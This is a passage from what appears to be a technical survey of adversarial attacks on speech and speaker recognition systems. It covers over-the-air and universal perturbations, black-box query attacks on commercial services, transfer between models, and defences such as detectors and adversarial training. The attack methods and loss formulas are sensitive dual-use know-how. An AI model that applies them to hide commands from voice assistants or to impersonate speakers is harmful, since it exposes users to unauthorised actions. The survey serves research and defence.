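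In groups of 25 listeners, between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal in each of the six clips, and nobody heard the target phrase. When they saw the list of eight phrases, most were not sure, but 46 people across all six clips chose one, and six of them (13%) were right, about what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the text was hidden, but Yakura and Sakuma's description of the clips as "almost unnoticeable" is harder to accept when up to 56% of listeners noticed something.

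Schönherr and colleagues objected that earlier attacks depended on particular equipment or on access to the room, and that one group had tested its examples only in an anechoic chamber, where the walls absorb echoes. Their own attack used only simulated rooms, up to 15 metres long and wide, and they drew a new room every ten gradient steps. They made 20 adversarial examples for each condition, played each one five times, and counted how many the Kaldi recogniser could transcribe exactly as the target.

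In a laboratory with a T₆₀ of 0.42 seconds, five of the 20 examples succeeded. As reverberation increased, the attack needed a longer simulated response:

| T₆₀ | WER against the target, response of 512 samples | WER against the target, response of 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 seconds | 42% (5 of 20 exact) | 33% (2 of 20 exact) |
| 0.51 seconds | 69% (1 of 20 exact) | 42% (2 of 20 exact) |
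| 0.65 seconds | 92% (none exact) | 69% (2 of 20 exact) |

The longer response quadrupled the computing time and lowered the segmental SNR from 7.6 to 3.2 dB. When the team added masking thresholds at the lowest reverberation, the WER rose to between 63% and 70%, and at most two examples succeeded.

They also played examples in three ordinary rooms. To block the direct path, they put the loudspeaker under a table or, in the case of the office, outside the open door:

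| Room | Direct path | Blocked path |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 40% WER, 2 of 20 exact | 71% WER, none exact |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 55% WER, 1 of 20 exact | 62% WER, none exact |
| Office, 31 m² | 74% WER, 1 of 20 exact | 83% WER, 1 of 20 exact |

An attacker does not need to know the room, but most attempts fail. Four of 60 examples succeeded with a direct path and one of 60 without it. Schönherr and colleagues note that an attacker who can prepare many examples needs only one to work. This is true if failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, but each one also plays an audibly altered recording to anyone in the room.

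The success rate may be low partly because the software stopped as soon as the attack worked in one simulated test room, whereas Qin and colleagues required success in several rooms at once.

Schönherr and colleagues also compared this general attack with one adapted to the laboratory. The general attack had a lower WER for speech, music and birdsong, and they concluded that it clearly did better. But they define success as an exact match, and by that measure each version succeeded with six of 60 examples. The general attack had five successes with speech and one with music, while the adapted attack had two with each kind of sound. The evidence supports the claim that an attacker doesn't need to know the room, but it doesn't show that the attack works better without that knowledge.

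Ettenhofer and colleagues cite another study in which attacks succeeded from up to 6 metres away, even without a direct path. But progress has not been steady, since Protopopov's 2026 attack on wav2vec 2.0 still failed most of the times it was played.

### One perturbation for many recordings

An attacker can combine a universal perturbation with speech in three ways. An additive perturbation plays over the speech from the first sample, so the recogniser receives x + δ. This suits files, where the attacker controls the alignment. An unsynchronised perturbation also plays over the speech, but it has to work at any delay between the two. A prepended perturbation comes before the speech and leaves the speech unchanged.

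The distinction matters most for live speech, because an attacker cannot know when someone will start talking. *GhostPrefix* (2026) points out that most additive attacks assume the perturbation is aligned with the speech, an assumption that fails when a system captures sound live. *AudioFool* (2023) describes two earlier solutions: repeating one perturbation endlessly, and using short pulses computed over random positions. It proposes a signal whose frequency content stays constant over time, so a delay makes little difference.

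A prepended perturbation does not need to match particular syllables, but it must still come before the speech. It fits the usual definition of an adversarial example, x + δ, only if x includes silence before the first word. That silence cannot mask the perturbation, so the listener hears it by itself.

To attack live speech in a real room, the attacker has to average over recordings, rooms and delays at the same time. Averaging over each of these rules out some details that a perturbation for a single file could exploit.

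### Tests on unseen recordings

A universal perturbation might work only on the recordings used to compute it, so the important test is on other recordings. In their untargeted attack on DeepSpeech, Neekhara and colleagues computed an additive perturbation of about nine seconds from 5,000 recordings and cut or padded it to the length of each new recording. They computed it by going through the 5,000 recordings one at a time. Whenever the perturbation changed too little of a transcript, they found a small addition that raised the CTC loss for the original text, added it to the perturbation and clipped the result to the limit.

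They counted an attack as successful if the character error rate (CER), the letter-by-letter equivalent of the WER, was above 50% relative to DeepSpeech's transcript of the clean clip. This excludes mere misspellings. These are the results on unseen recordings:

| Limit, in 16-bit steps | Mean dBx(δ) | Success rate | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −42 dB | 56% | 64% |
| 200 | −36 dB | 80% | 95% |
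| 300 | −32 dB | 89% | 111% |
| 400 | −30 dB | 88% | 107% |

At a limit of 300 steps, the success rate was 89.5% on the training recordings and 89.1% on the unseen ones, so the perturbation generalised beyond its training data. Random noise with the same peak was much less effective. The perturbation also caused errors in a recogniser with a different design, but its success rate there was only 42% at 300 steps.

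Abdoli and colleagues attacked five classifiers of city sounds, such as dog barks and gunshots, and one classifier of spoken commands. They compared going through recordings one at a time with minimising a loss over batches of recordings, which is closer to the average in the formula. For the city sounds, they computed each perturbation from 1,000 clips and tested it on 874 others.

Against one network, an untargeted perturbation computed clip by clip succeeded on 91% of the training clips but only 41% of unseen clips. The batch method succeeded on 90% of the training clips and 88% of unseen ones, but its perturbation was louder (an SNR of 20 dB instead of 25 dB), so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of averaging. Across all five networks, the batch method succeeded on 83 to 92% of unseen clips in untargeted attacks and 85 to 97% in targeted ones.

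The batch method worked to some extent even when the team computed a perturbation from a single recording. These perturbations fooled one of the networks on an average of 70% of unseen clips in untargeted attacks and 60% in targeted ones, at SNRs of 18 to 20 dB. Such a perturbation must exploit something in the classifier that depends little on the recording.

Abdoli and colleagues judge audibility by a range of −15 to −45 dB for dBx(δ) that people supposedly tolerate. The same range covered 95% of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, but that reflects how loud their attack needed to be and does not measure what listeners tolerate. Several of the universal perturbations on city sounds were louder than this range allows, up to −10 dB. Vadillo and Santana's listening test showed that even a stricter limit does not make such perturbations inaudible.

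Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, used a prepended sound to stop Whisper from transcribing anything. The team looked for a sound $\delta$ that makes Whisper's end marker the most likely first token. With $[\delta,x_j]$ for the sound followed by the j-th of J training recordings, they solved

$$\max_\delta\;\prod_{j=1}^{J}P\big(\text{end}\mid[\delta,x_j]\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.02$$

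Maximising this product is the same as minimising the average of −ln P, so this is again the formula for a universal perturbation, with a one-token target.

The team computed a separate 0.64-second sound for each of eight Whisper models and tested it on unseen LibriSpeech recordings. The models produced empty transcripts for 97.8% to 99.7% of the recordings, while a random sound of the same length had no such effect. The computed sounds often also worked on other collections of speech and when Whisper was translating instead of transcribing.

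The attack failed mostly on long recordings. With the medium-sized multilingual model, the recordings that the attack failed to silence contained 43 words on average, compared with 17 for the rest. Even for these longer recordings, the attack cut the average transcript to 25 words. An attacker could therefore hide many short utterances from a system that screens speech for abuse, though a long speech might be partly transcribed. Raina and colleagues also suggest that people could use the method to protect private conversations from automatic transcription.

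Raina and colleagues describe the sound as imperceptible because it is short and quieter than typical speech, but this is weak evidence. The limit of 0.02 is about 655 steps of 16-bit audio, and *WaveGuard* calls 500 steps fairly perceptible. Raina and colleagues also expect the sound to resemble static, which may not arouse suspicion but is probably audible.

### Why a chosen sentence is harder

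An untargeted universal perturbation can cause different errors in different recordings, but a targeted one has to produce the same text whatever the person is saying.

Silence is also a chosen output, but it requires only one token, the end marker. Suppose a universal perturbation makes Whisper produce each desired token in 98% of cases, independently of the others. It will then silence 98% of recordings but produce a complete 20-token sentence in only 67%. At 90% per token, it will still silence 90% of recordings but produce the complete sentence in only 12%. Real tokens are not independent, since one wrong token changes what follows, but longer targets still give the attack more chances to fail.

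The attacker also can't use the original recording, because a universal perturbation has to produce the target by itself and override speech the attacker has never heard. Even when Carlini and Wagner attacked single files, silence was their easiest target.

Classifiers are a useful comparison because every target is a single label. Abdoli and colleagues' targeted perturbations succeeded on unseen recordings of city sounds about as often as their untargeted ones, and were quieter in most cases. This does not show that targeted attacks are easier, because the untargeted attacks had to fool the classifier by a larger margin. But it suggests that choosing the output adds little difficulty when the output is one label, and that much of the difficulty of targeting a speech recogniser comes from the length of the sentence.

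Researchers have nevertheless computed universal perturbations that force a chosen transcription. *DUAP* (2026) credits Zong and colleagues with such an attack, and Lu and colleagues reported one on several types of recogniser in 2021. The earlier prepended attack silenced Whisper. *GhostPrefix* extends it to force chosen text, and to work on CTC recognisers and recognisers that include a large language model.

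## Attacks without access to the model's weights

Companies that sell speech recognition rarely publish their models' weights, so an attacker usually can't compute the gradients that most of the attacks described so far use. Some systems return a score with every answer, while others return only the final text or decision. In the hardest case, the attacker can't query the system at all before the attack.

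### What replaces the gradient

Suppose a classifier labels a recording "yes" and an attacker wants the label to be "no". The attacker adds different random noise to three copies, and the classifier gives "no" a probability of 2%, 5% and 10%. It still labels all three "yes", but the third copy is the best one to continue from because its probability of "no" is highest. The attacker can move towards the target by repeating such comparisons, without knowing anything about the network's internals.

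If the system returns only the label, the attacker cannot tell which of the three copies is the most promising. They can instead start with a recording that already produces the target, such as the spoken command itself. They gradually change it to resemble the harmless recording, checking after each change that the system still returns the target. Each answer shows only whether the last change went too far, so this search usually takes more queries.

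An attacker who can't query the target can compute the adversarial example on a substitute, normally another model whose weights they have, and hope that it transfers. Alternatively, they can exploit the signal processing that most speech systems share.

### Genetic search, from single words to phrases

Alzantot and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network that recognises single words, such as "left" and "stop", with 90% accuracy. They used a genetic search, which needs no gradients, partly because they thought there was no efficient way to compute gradients through the MFCC features. Carlini and Wagner showed an efficient way to do so in the same year, but a genetic search is still useful to an attacker who doesn't have the weights.

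The search begins with a population of copies of the recording, each with random noise in the lowest bits of some samples. The software takes the classifier's probability for the target word, $s_i$, as the fitness of copy i, and chooses parents for the next generation with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The temperature T sets how strongly the search favours the best copies. With T = 0.05, the three copies in the example would have chances of 13%, 23% and 64% of being chosen as a parent. Each child takes some audio samples from one parent and the rest from the other, and the software occasionally adds new noise to the child. The search ends when the classifier outputs the target or after 500 generations.

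The team took 50 clips of each of ten words and tried to turn every clip into each of the other nine words. Of these 4,500 attempts, 87% succeeded, in a median time of 37 seconds. The paper doesn't report the number of queries, or the population size needed to calculate it. With 20 copies per generation, for example, 500 generations would take 10,000 queries. The search needs the model's probabilities to rank its copies, although Abdullah and colleagues list the attack as needing only the label.

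Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, extended the search to DeepSpeech. They scored each copy by the CTC loss for the target phrase, and limited the noise to frequencies above 7 kHz, where it is harder to hear. They also made the mutation rate p depend on progress:

$$p_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,p_{\text{old}}+\frac{\beta}{|s_{\text{now}}-s_{\text{before}}|}$$

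Here s is the best score in a generation, and α and β are constants. When the score hardly changes, the fraction becomes large and the search tries more new noise, which helps it escape local optima.

Random changes become inefficient near the end, when only a few places in the recording still need adjusting. Once the transcript was within two letters of the target, the attack therefore estimated the gradient by changing individual samples slightly and measuring the effect on the loss. Doing this for every sample of a five-second clip would take 80,000 queries per estimate, so the attack tested only 100 randomly chosen samples at each step.

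The team tried 100 recordings, each with a random two-word target. DeepSpeech output the exact target for 22% of them within 1,000 generations and for 35% within 3,000. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack needed about 300,000 queries per example. It also lists a later attack, SGEA, that succeeded every time with about the same number of queries, so using scores does not inherently limit an attack to a low success rate.

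Taori and colleagues also report that the transcripts were 89% similar to the targets, but this figure overstates the attack's success. They divided the average difference between transcript and target, 2.3 letters, by the length of the original transcript. A target of two common words has only about 11 characters, so dividing by the target's length would give a similarity closer to 80%.

The attack also needs DeepSpeech's probabilities for every character in every frame to compute the CTC loss. A commercial service would not normally return these, so Abdullah and colleagues class the attack as grey-box.

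### FakeBob and speaker recognition

FakeBob, the attack in *Who is Real Bob?*, uses scores to estimate a gradient and then follows it in the usual small steps. Its hardest task is to attack a system that names the best-matching speaker but rejects anyone whose score is below a threshold τ. If $S_t$ is the target speaker's score and $S_i$ the score of another enrolled speaker, the attack minimises

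$$\max\Big\{\max\big(\tau,\;\max_{i\ne t}S_i\big)-S_t,\;-\kappa\Big\}$$

With a threshold of 1.45, a score of 1.10 for the target speaker and 0.90 for the next best speaker, the loss is 0.35. The loss reaches zero when the target speaker's score reaches the threshold. A positive κ makes the attack continue until that score exceeds the required score by κ, as a safety margin.

To estimate the gradient of this loss f, the software sends m noisy versions of the current recording x′ to the system and computes

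$$\nabla f(x')\approx\frac{1}{m\,\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{m}f(x'+\sigma u_j)\,u_j$$

where $u_j$ is a random noise pattern and σ is its size. FakeBob uses 25 patterns, adding each one once and subtracting it once, so m is 50. If adding a pattern gives a higher loss than subtracting it, the estimate points along that pattern and the attack steps the other way. A three-second clip has 48,000 samples, so 25 patterns give only a very rough estimate. Most of the error changes from step to step, though, while the useful part adds up.

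To estimate the acceptance threshold τ, FakeBob starts with a rejected recording and sets a target about a tenth above its highest score. It alters the recording until the score reaches the target, then raises the target and repeats. As soon as the system accepts the recording, FakeBob takes the current score as its estimate. For one Kaldi system with a threshold of 1.45, this produced an estimate of 1.47 after about ten minutes.

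When FakeBob could change each audio sample by at most 0.002 (about 66 steps of 16-bit audio), 99% of its attacks succeeded on two older statistical speaker recognisers from Kaldi, at an SNR of about 31 dB. The attacks took an average of 1,900 queries on one system and 4,300 on the other. On the system that took more queries, imitating a speaker of the other sex took 7,000 queries, against 1,600 for the same sex, but worked just as often. Both systems also accepted 8 to 11% of ordinary impostors, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because FakeBob also succeeded in every test on Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese system that wrongly accepted only 0.15%.

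For speaker identification, Microsoft's Azure service returned only a decision and one of three confidence levels, without scores. The team therefore computed adversarial examples on one of its own systems and relied on them transferring to Azure. This required a limit on the perturbation 25 times as large, and Azure identified 26 of 100 examples as the target speaker, at an SNR of 6.8 dB. When the team played the successful ones through a loudspeaker, 70% still worked, so an attacker could expect about 18% of all examples to work this way.

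Azure's separate verification service was harder to fool. It rejected 190 of 200 examples as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten. The paper reports a 10% success rate, which leaves out the rejected examples. Counting all 200 attempts, the rate is 0.5%. In a listening test, 85% of participants also heard noise in the loud examples that worked over the air, compared with 11% for ordinary recordings.

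### Commercial services

Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack by Chen, Yuan and colleagues, targets commercial speech recognisers and uses their confidence scores. Zheng and colleagues repeated it for comparison with their own attacks, which use only final decisions or no queries at all:

| Attack | Target | Queries per example | Success | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeBob | Talentedsoft, speaker verification | 2,500 | 100% | – |
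| FakeBob, by transfer | Azure, speaker identification | none | 26% | 6.8 dB |
| Devil's Whisper, repeated by Zheng and colleagues | five speech-to-text services | about 1,500 | about 50% | – |
| Zheng and colleagues, final text only | five speech-to-text services | about 30,000 | 100% | 14.4 dB |
| Zheng and colleagues, final decision only | two speaker-recognition services | about 10,000 | 100% | 14.1 dB |
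| Zheng and colleagues, no queries, over the air | five voice assistants | none | 52% | 9.7 dB |

A company can easily stop returning scores, and Zheng and colleagues note that ordinary users would hardly miss them. Their results show that attacks still work without scores but take more queries. In speaker recognition, their attack took about twice as many queries as they list for FakeBob, although the two attacks had different targets.

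The comparison with Devil's Whisper is less clear. Three of the five services returned no confidence scores, so Zheng and colleagues had to run the attack without the step that uses them. The 50% therefore partly reflects services it was not designed for.

The number of queries is a practical obstacle. With five-second clips, 30,000 queries add up to about 42 hours of audio for a single adversarial example. As Abdullah and colleagues mention, most services charge for each query, and many nearly identical recordings could alert the operator. An attacker who needs only one recording to play to many victims might still find this worthwhile.

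These perturbations are also larger than those from white-box attacks. At an SNR of 14 dB, the perturbation's RMS value is about a fifth of the recording's. By the rough conversion used earlier, that is about 3.5 times as large as in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The attack without queries fooled Siri, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and two other assistants about half the time. After hearing the recordings once, volunteers recognised only 6.4% of them as the target command. The attack uses gradients from a local model to rebuild important parts of the spoken command inside another recording. The assistants may therefore be recognising fragments of real speech that people miss, so the result does not prove that ordinary perturbations transfer well.

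### Almost no transfer between copies of DeepSpeech

Abdullah and colleagues argued that perturbations optimised against one recogniser pose little threat to a commercial one. If an attacker can't see the commercial system's weights or make hundreds of thousands of queries to it, the perturbation has to transfer from the recogniser it was optimised against. Transfer should be easiest between recognisers that differ as little as possible, so if it fails there, it is unlikely to work against an unknown system.

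To test this, they trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech recordings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They then trained more copies with identical seeds. They used 98 recordings that all the models transcribed correctly and 11 target phrases, such as "open the door" and "delete my messages". For each combination, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on one model for 1,000 steps and saved quiet and louder adversarial examples.

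None of the 17,243 examples produced the target text on another copy, even one trained with the same seed. The target was not even among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts. The team then tried projected gradient descent, which can push an example well past the point where it first succeeds. This gave another 239,968 examples, and again none transferred. (The counts for the individual phrases add up to 304,261, because the printed total leaves out "open the door".)

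These totals overstate the evidence because many examples came from the same recording and target. But even if each of the 1,078 combinations in the first experiment counted as one independent trial, a true transfer rate above about 0.3% would be unlikely. The finding is therefore strong for DeepSpeech and this kind of attack.

Transfer was possible when the target was very close to the original text. The team used the model's own second and third choices as targets, for example "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb":

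| Target | Quiet examples that transferred | Louder examples that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Second most likely transcript | 6.5% | 40% |
| Third most likely transcript | 3.0% | 31% |

The margin evidently matters, as it did for DeepFool's examples against sound classifiers, and louder examples have a larger margin. Transferring an unrelated phrase would also require many of the two models' decision boundaries to nearly coincide.

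Abdullah and colleagues attribute the differences between copies to graphics processors, which don't always carry out calculations in the same order. Tiny rounding differences can grow during training and leave two copies with different decision boundaries. This can explain why models with the same seed differ, but not why adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers, which are also trained on graphics processors, and fail to transfer between copies of DeepSpeech. The researchers conclude that some inherent property of speech recognisers must be responsible. In a 2022 follow-up, some of them named MFCC features, recurrent networks and the large number of possible outputs as obstacles to transfer.

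The survey found one partial exception. *CommanderSong*'s examples, computed on Kaldi, also worked on iFlytek's service, though not on DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspected that iFlytek had fine-tuned a pretrained Kaldi model by training it further on its own data. Fine-tuning might leave many of the model's decision boundaries unchanged.

### Attacks on the signal processing

Abdullah and colleagues use the term "signal-processing attacks" for attacks that exploit differences between human hearing and the way a recogniser extracts features, as the mangled "OK Google" commands did. These attacks don't search for the weak points of one network, so the argument against transfer does not apply to them, and they should work on most recognisers that use similar features.

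These attacks need at most about 15 queries and a few seconds of computation. In the survey's overview, one of them worked on 12 speech and speaker recognition systems with different designs, while most of the optimised attacks had been tested on only one system. Because these attacks target the processing that comes before the neural network, retraining the network may not help much.

Signal-processing attacks give the attacker less control than optimised attacks. At the time of the survey, they could hide a chosen command in audio that sounds like noise, or cause clean-sounding speech to be misrecognised. Nobody had used them to make a recogniser output a chosen sentence from a recording that still sounded normal. Optimised attacks can do this, so it matters whether they transfer to other models.

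### Transfer between pretrained recognisers

Abdullah and colleagues thought their results would apply to future recognisers because DeepSpeech, like those systems, uses a neural network. But DeepSpeech learns only from transcribed speech. Many newer recognisers first go through self-supervised pretraining, in which they learn from untranscribed recordings by predicting parts of the sound hidden from them. Developers then fine-tune them on transcribed speech.

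In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) attacked recognisers of this kind, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, a similar model with a different pretraining task. They used 85 LibriSpeech recordings of three to seven seconds and gave each a target sentence of similar length. To keep the perturbation from relying too much on one model, they minimised the combined loss of a wav2vec 2.0 and a HuBERT model over 10,000 steps. They then kept the version that worked best on a third pretrained model.

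They also left dropout on. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, and developers normally turn it off afterwards. With dropout on, the perturbation has to work on a slightly different network at every step, which helps it transfer to other models, much as averaging over rooms helps an attack work in more than one room. Turning dropout off made the attack on the known model faster, but the perturbation no longer transferred.

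At an average SNR of 30 dB, the team tested the examples on 12 other recognisers:

| Recognisers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same kind of recordings as the attacked models | 50 to 81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on other or additional recordings | 20 and 22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6 to 8% | 63 to 91% |

Targeted success here is one minus the word error rate against the target, with negative values set to zero. This is more lenient than the exact match that the DeepSpeech experiment required. Still, when a recogniser outputs half of the attacker's words, the attack is clearly moving the transcript towards the target, which never happened with the copies of DeepSpeech.

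The best result, 81%, was on a larger version of HuBERT pretrained on the same recordings as the model the team attacked. Results were much lower for models pretrained on other data, so knowing what data the target's developers used helps an attacker. The table alone doesn't prove that pretraining is the cause, since the recognisers also differ in design and accuracy.

To separate these factors, Olivier and colleagues compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with and without pretraining. They scored the examples by matching letters, a measure on which two unrelated sentences match by about 15 to 20%. Examples computed on well-trained pretrained models scored 25 to 47% on models with different pretraining, but only 7 to 11% on models trained from scratch. Examples computed on models trained from scratch scored 19 to 23% on other models trained from scratch, hardly more than chance, and 2 to 4% on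 pretrained models.

The models trained from scratch were less accurate, with word error rates of 9 to 11% on ordinary speech, which could have distorted the comparison. The team therefore also attacked a pretrained model that it had fine-tuned on only ten hours of transcribed speech. This model's error rate was also about 11%, but adversarial examples computed on larger pretrained models scored about 43% on it. This is good evidence that pretraining itself makes transfer easier. A strong substitute model also helps, since attacks computed on pretrained models with little fine-tuning transferred poorly.

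Olivier and colleagues attribute the difference to how many features two models share. Speech is highly redundant, so a network that only has to transcribe it can use many different subsets of the sound's features, and two such networks may learn to rely on different ones. A network that has to predict hidden parts of the sound needs to learn nearly everything about it. Two networks pretrained this way should therefore share more features, including those that a perturbation exploits.

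A chosen sentence would need much more of this overlap, since even a five-word target is one of about 10²⁶ possible sequences of English words. The team tested this part of the explanation in two ways. With an image classifier, they required a chosen order for the top few labels instead of only a chosen top label. As they fixed more labels, the transfer rate fell from over 30% to about 10%, roughly chance level, while success on the original model stayed above 95%. With five small speech recognisers trained without self-supervision, they tried only to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. On average, 18% of those examples transferred.

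These tests support the idea that precise targets transfer badly. They don't show that pretrained models share more features, which Olivier and colleagues offer as a hypothesis because it would be difficult to measure directly. The idea about targets also fits FakeBob, whose target is a single speaker. FakeBob examples made on one speaker recogniser transferred to others 34 to 68% of the time. For examples made on another, the rate ranged from 5% on a system of a different type to 100% on systems that differed in only one setting. However, FakeBob used much louder perturbations in these tests, which also helps transfer.

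The 2022 results agree with the DeepSpeech experiment in that targeted examples again failed to transfer between models trained from scratch. But they make it less likely that a result for DeepSpeech holds for neural recognisers in general. An attacker may not need a near-perfect copy of the target if the attacker's model and the target learned from similar untranscribed speech. Services built on a publicly available pretrained model may therefore be more vulnerable than those built on a model trained from scratch, though Olivier and colleagues tested only public models, not commercial services.

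In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), perturbations computed on CTC recognisers hardly affected Whisper-small, which suggests that transfer still depends on how similar the models are. Whisper has a different design and was trained on transcribed speech, so if shared features explain transfer, attacks aimed at a chosen sentence should transfer poorly to it. But the 2026 test measured general transcription errors, which usually transfer more easily. In 2022, untargeted success rates were at least 63% even for the recognisers without pretraining. Whisper's resistance in the 2026 test may therefore also reflect a quieter or less transferable attack.

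## Defences and how well they hold

Most attacks in the studies so far targeted undefended systems. A defender can change the recording before the model receives it, try to detect attacks, train the model on adversarial examples, or add noise to the input. Nearly all these defences stop some perturbations. An adaptive attack is a harder test, because the attacker knows the defence and computes the perturbation to account for it. Results without an adaptive attack are weak evidence, since they only show that the defence disrupts perturbations made for a different system.

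### Attacking the defence and the model together

If m is a processing step that the defender puts in front of the model f, an adaptive attacker with white-box access treats the two as a single model. For an untargeted attack, this means solving

$$\max_\delta\;J\big(f(m(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad D(\delta)\le\varepsilon$$

If the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can approximate one, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the loss over many random draws, much as over-the-air attacks average it over different rooms.

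Even an adaptive attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is if the attacker only approximates the defence's gradient. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* used a variational autoencoder to defend a system that identifies 40 speakers. The autoencoder is a network that compresses a spectrogram and rebuilds it, ideally without the perturbation. An iterated attack that changed each sample by at most 0.001 (33 steps of 16-bit audio) cut the undefended system's accuracy to 2.3%. With the autoencoder in place, accuracy under attack was 71.4% when the attacker approximated the autoencoder's gradient, but only 22.3% when the attacker used the exact gradient.

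### Transforming the input

Many perturbations are delicate, so a defender can try to destroy them by altering every incoming recording a little. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* tested 22 transformations on a statistical system that identifies ten speakers. These are some of the accuracies under untargeted attacks whose attacker did not know about the transformation:

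| Transformation | No attack | Quiet attack (53 dB) | Same attack with a large margin (30 dB) | Projected gradient descent, 10 steps (33 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Coarser rounding of samples | 86.8% | 86.8% | 49.9% | 61.2% |
| Random noise | 89.2% | 89.1% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| Low-pass filter | 96.9% | 84.6% | 0% | 0% |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6% | 87.4% | 0% | 0% |
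| Opus speech compression | 88.6% | 84.0% | 31.5% | 17.4% |

The quiet attack uses the smallest perturbation it can find that changes the label, so almost any further change to the audio undoes it. MP3 compression therefore appears highly effective against this attack, but useless against the other two. An attacker can defeat some transformations without knowing about them by making the perturbation larger than the minimum needed to change the label.

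Adaptive attacks with white-box access weakened most of the other defences. Compression held up better at a constant bit rate than at a variable one. When the bit rate varied with the sound, the attacker could compute gradients as if compression did nothing. This cut accuracy under the quiet attack by about 60% for MP3 and 70% for AAC, a similar format, and lowered the SNR by at most 4.1 dB. At a constant bit rate, the same approximation worked badly, and the attack needed perturbations 18 to 20 dB louder.

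The paper concludes that this kind of adaptive attack fails to evade constant-bit-rate compression. But the ordinary ten-step attack had already reduced accuracy to 0% with constant-rate MP3 and 2.8% with constant-rate AAC. When an adaptive attack does no better than an ordinary one, it is more likely that the attack is poor than that the defence is strong.

Random noise was more useful against attackers who could only query the system, because it made their gradient estimates unreliable. Attackers with the model's weights could average over the noise or use a larger margin.

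Transforming audio to protect a speech recogniser can also make it less accurate on unaltered speech, according to *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018). Halving the sampling rate and then restoring it reduced the recognition of *CommanderSong*'s hidden commands from 100% to 8%, but nearly quadrupled DeepSpeech's error rate on unaltered LibriSpeech recordings. Rounding samples to multiples of 256 raised that error rate by only 13%. Yang and colleagues easily overcame such transformations with adaptive attacks.

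A more elaborate transformation uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic audio by removing a little of the noise at a time. AudioPure, a defence of this kind, adds enough noise to a recording to mask a small perturbation, then uses the model to recover clean sound. The added noise is random and the recovery needs repeated passes through a large network, so exact gradients take a lot of computation. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to test the defence with approximate gradients, which gave a very misleading result for the autoencoder.

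### Detecting an attack

A detector can reject a suspicious recording without recovering the original speech. Yang and colleagues based theirs on temporal dependency, the way each part of a recording relates to what comes before and after it. Suppose somebody says "the weather will be fine tomorrow" and a perturbation changes the transcript to "please open the front door now". If the recogniser receives only the first half of the recording, it may return "the weather will" or a jumble rather than "please open the", because the attacker optimised the perturbation for the whole clip.

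One detector transcribes the first part of a recording separately, compares the result with the matching part of the full transcript, and flags the recording if the two differ too much. Ordinary speech normally gives similar text both times. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the detector's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Common Voice. An AUC of 0.936 means that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean recording 93.6% of the time. It also caught all the *CommanderSong* examples it was tested on.

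Yang and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks, including some in which the attacker knew where the detector would cut the recording, and reported that the detector withstood them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then attacked the hardest version, which chooses the cut at random. The remedy is to make the perturbation work on partial recordings too. If $(x+\delta)_{1:k}$ is the first portion k of the recording and $t_{1:k}$ the matching part of the target text, the attacker can minimise a loss such as

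$$\mathrm{CTC}(x+\delta,\,t)+\sum_k\mathrm{CTC}\big((x+\delta)_{1:k},\,t_{1:k}\big)$$

together with the size of the perturbation. According to *WaveGuard*, this approach fooled the detector 100% of the time and added very little to the perturbation. The earlier attacks had been inconsistent only because nothing in their loss rewarded consistency.

*WaveGuard* detects adversarial audio by comparing the transcript of a recording with the transcript of a transformed copy. If the transformation disrupts the perturbation, only the untransformed recording produces the attacker's target text, so the transcripts differ. An adaptive attacker has to find a perturbation that produces the same text from both versions, which is harder if the transformation discards much of the signal.

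Another approach is to train a network to recognise the traces that attacks leave. Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, trained one on attacks against speaker recognition. It correctly labelled 98.8% of clean recordings and misclassified fewer than 3% of the examples from each type of attack as clean, but the training data included all these types. In another test, the team withheld Carlini and Wagner's attacks from training and tested whether the network could tell if a recording contained the same attack as an earlier one. The equal error rate, at which misses and false alarms are equally common, was 8 to 13% for known attacks and 37 to 44% for the withheld ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

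The detector also transferred poorly to attacks on a speech recogniser. It labelled only 31.2% of the clean recordings as clean, so using it as a filter would block most legitimate speech. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, so an adaptive attacker could presumably evade it more often.

### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the correct answer anyway:

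$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{D(\delta)\le\varepsilon}J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Each step of adversarial training attacks the current model by searching for perturbations that maximise its loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed recordings. There is no separate filter or detector to bypass, so an ordinary white-box attack on the finished model is already adaptive, meaning that it takes the defence into account. The main drawbacks are the computing time needed to run an attack at every training step and lower accuracy on unaltered recordings.

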